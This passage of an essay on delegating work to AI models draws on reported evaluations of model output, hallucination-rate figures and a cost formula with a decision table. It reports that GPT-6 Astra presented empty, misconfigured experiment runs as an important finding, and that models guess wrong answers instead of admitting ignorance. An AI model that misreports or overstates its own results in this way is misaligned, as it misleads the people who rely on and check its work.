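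Schwartz thinks models have plenty of ideas but lack "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. This is a reason to ask a model for many ideas and have someone experienced choose among them.

Schwartz's experience is nearly a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. A current model might well avoid the mistakes Schwartz found, but if it still makes a few, each could be harder to notice among the correct steps.

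### Work with no exact standard

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

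In one failure, the result looked reasonable, as Schwartz's central formula did. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented these empty results as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people,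 so asking a model to choose the best of its own drafts may not help much.

In the October test, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar divide in AI research, where agents make progress when success is easy to verify. Jackson observed the opposite pattern.

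Jackson's and Epoch's accounts are compatible, because Jackson mostly asked for ideas and Epoch asked for finished work. If a model suggests twenty features for an app and three are good, the person can keep those three after spending a few minutes on the others. But if only three parts of a research article are good, somebody has to rewrite the rest. Epoch found the same difference within research, where models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

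Open questions work best when the person wants material to choose from. Jackson recommends several that people rarely think of asking, such as what is wrong with their own solution, how someone might refute it, or what they are missing when something seems obvious. Bad answers do little harm because the person understands the subject and can ignore them.

### Plain questions of fact

"When did this bridge open?" is already precise, so a longer specification would add nothing. The model may still make up a date.

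The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

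A rate of 59% means that a model guesses wrongly on 59% of the questions it doesn't know, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The one with a rate of 59% would guess wrongly on about 24 of the other 40, so 24 of its 84 answers, or 29%, would be wrong. The one with a rate of 4% would give one or two wrong answers out of about 62, or less than 3%. On easier questions both would make fewer mistakes, because they would know more of the answers.

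The person asking sees only a date, whether the model knew it or guessed. With a rate as high as 59%, an answer is weak evidence that the model knew the date. The person can usually check it easily by asking for a source and opening it.

That works less well when the answer is that something doesn't exist. After consulting a model, students in Jackson's class insisted that their software framework lacked certain features, though the public documentation described them and a quick search would have found them. But confirming that a feature is missing means reading all the documentation, much like checking the contract summary for omissions.

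### Choosing between them

Suppose an open request has a probability *p* of giving a result that turns out to be wrong, and specifying and checking would reduce this to *q*. If a wrong result costs *L* and the specifying and checking cost *C*, the extra work is worthwhile when

(p − q) × L > C.

How far *q* falls below *p* depends largely on whether the person knows the goal. If a result is hard to check, *C* rises and *q* may also stay high.

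A manager wants to know how many customers the company lost, and a wrong figure would take 40 hours to correct. If specifying the problem and checking the result cut the chance of a wrong figure from 50% to 5%, that saves 18 hours on average, so it is worth doing even if it takes a whole working day. If a gardening club specifies a website that doesn't suit it, the specification might cut the chance of ending up with the wrong website only from 50% to 45%. If the wrong website wastes ten hours, the specification saves half an hour on average, which is less than the time needed to write it.

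If the wrong website would waste 100 hours, the formula favors a three-hour specification because it saves five hours. But the club would still have a 45% chance of getting the wrong website, so it would do better to find out what members want first, using drafts that nobody depends on.

| Is the goal known? | Can someone check the result? | Cost of an error | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Low | Ask an open question and compare several attempts |
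| No | Either | High | Explore with drafts that nobody relies on, then write a specification |
| Yes | Easily | Low | Ask briefly and try out the result |
| Yes | Easily | High | State exactly what counts as correct, leave the method open, and check |
| Yes | With difficulty | Low | Ask, and accept that some answers will be wrong |
| Yes | With difficulty | High | Divide the work into steps that an expert can check, or don't delegate it |

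Mollick's video belongs in the first row and Schwartz's paper in the last. Work can also move between rows. The physicists began without a general formula for any number of gluons, and a candidate formula from the model then gave them an exact claim to prove.

People can easily overestimate how well they can check a result. A wrong formula at the center of Schwartz's own paper looked right to him at first, even though he wrote a well-known textbook on quantum field theory. Anyone unsure whether they would notice a wrong answer should assume the result is hard to check.
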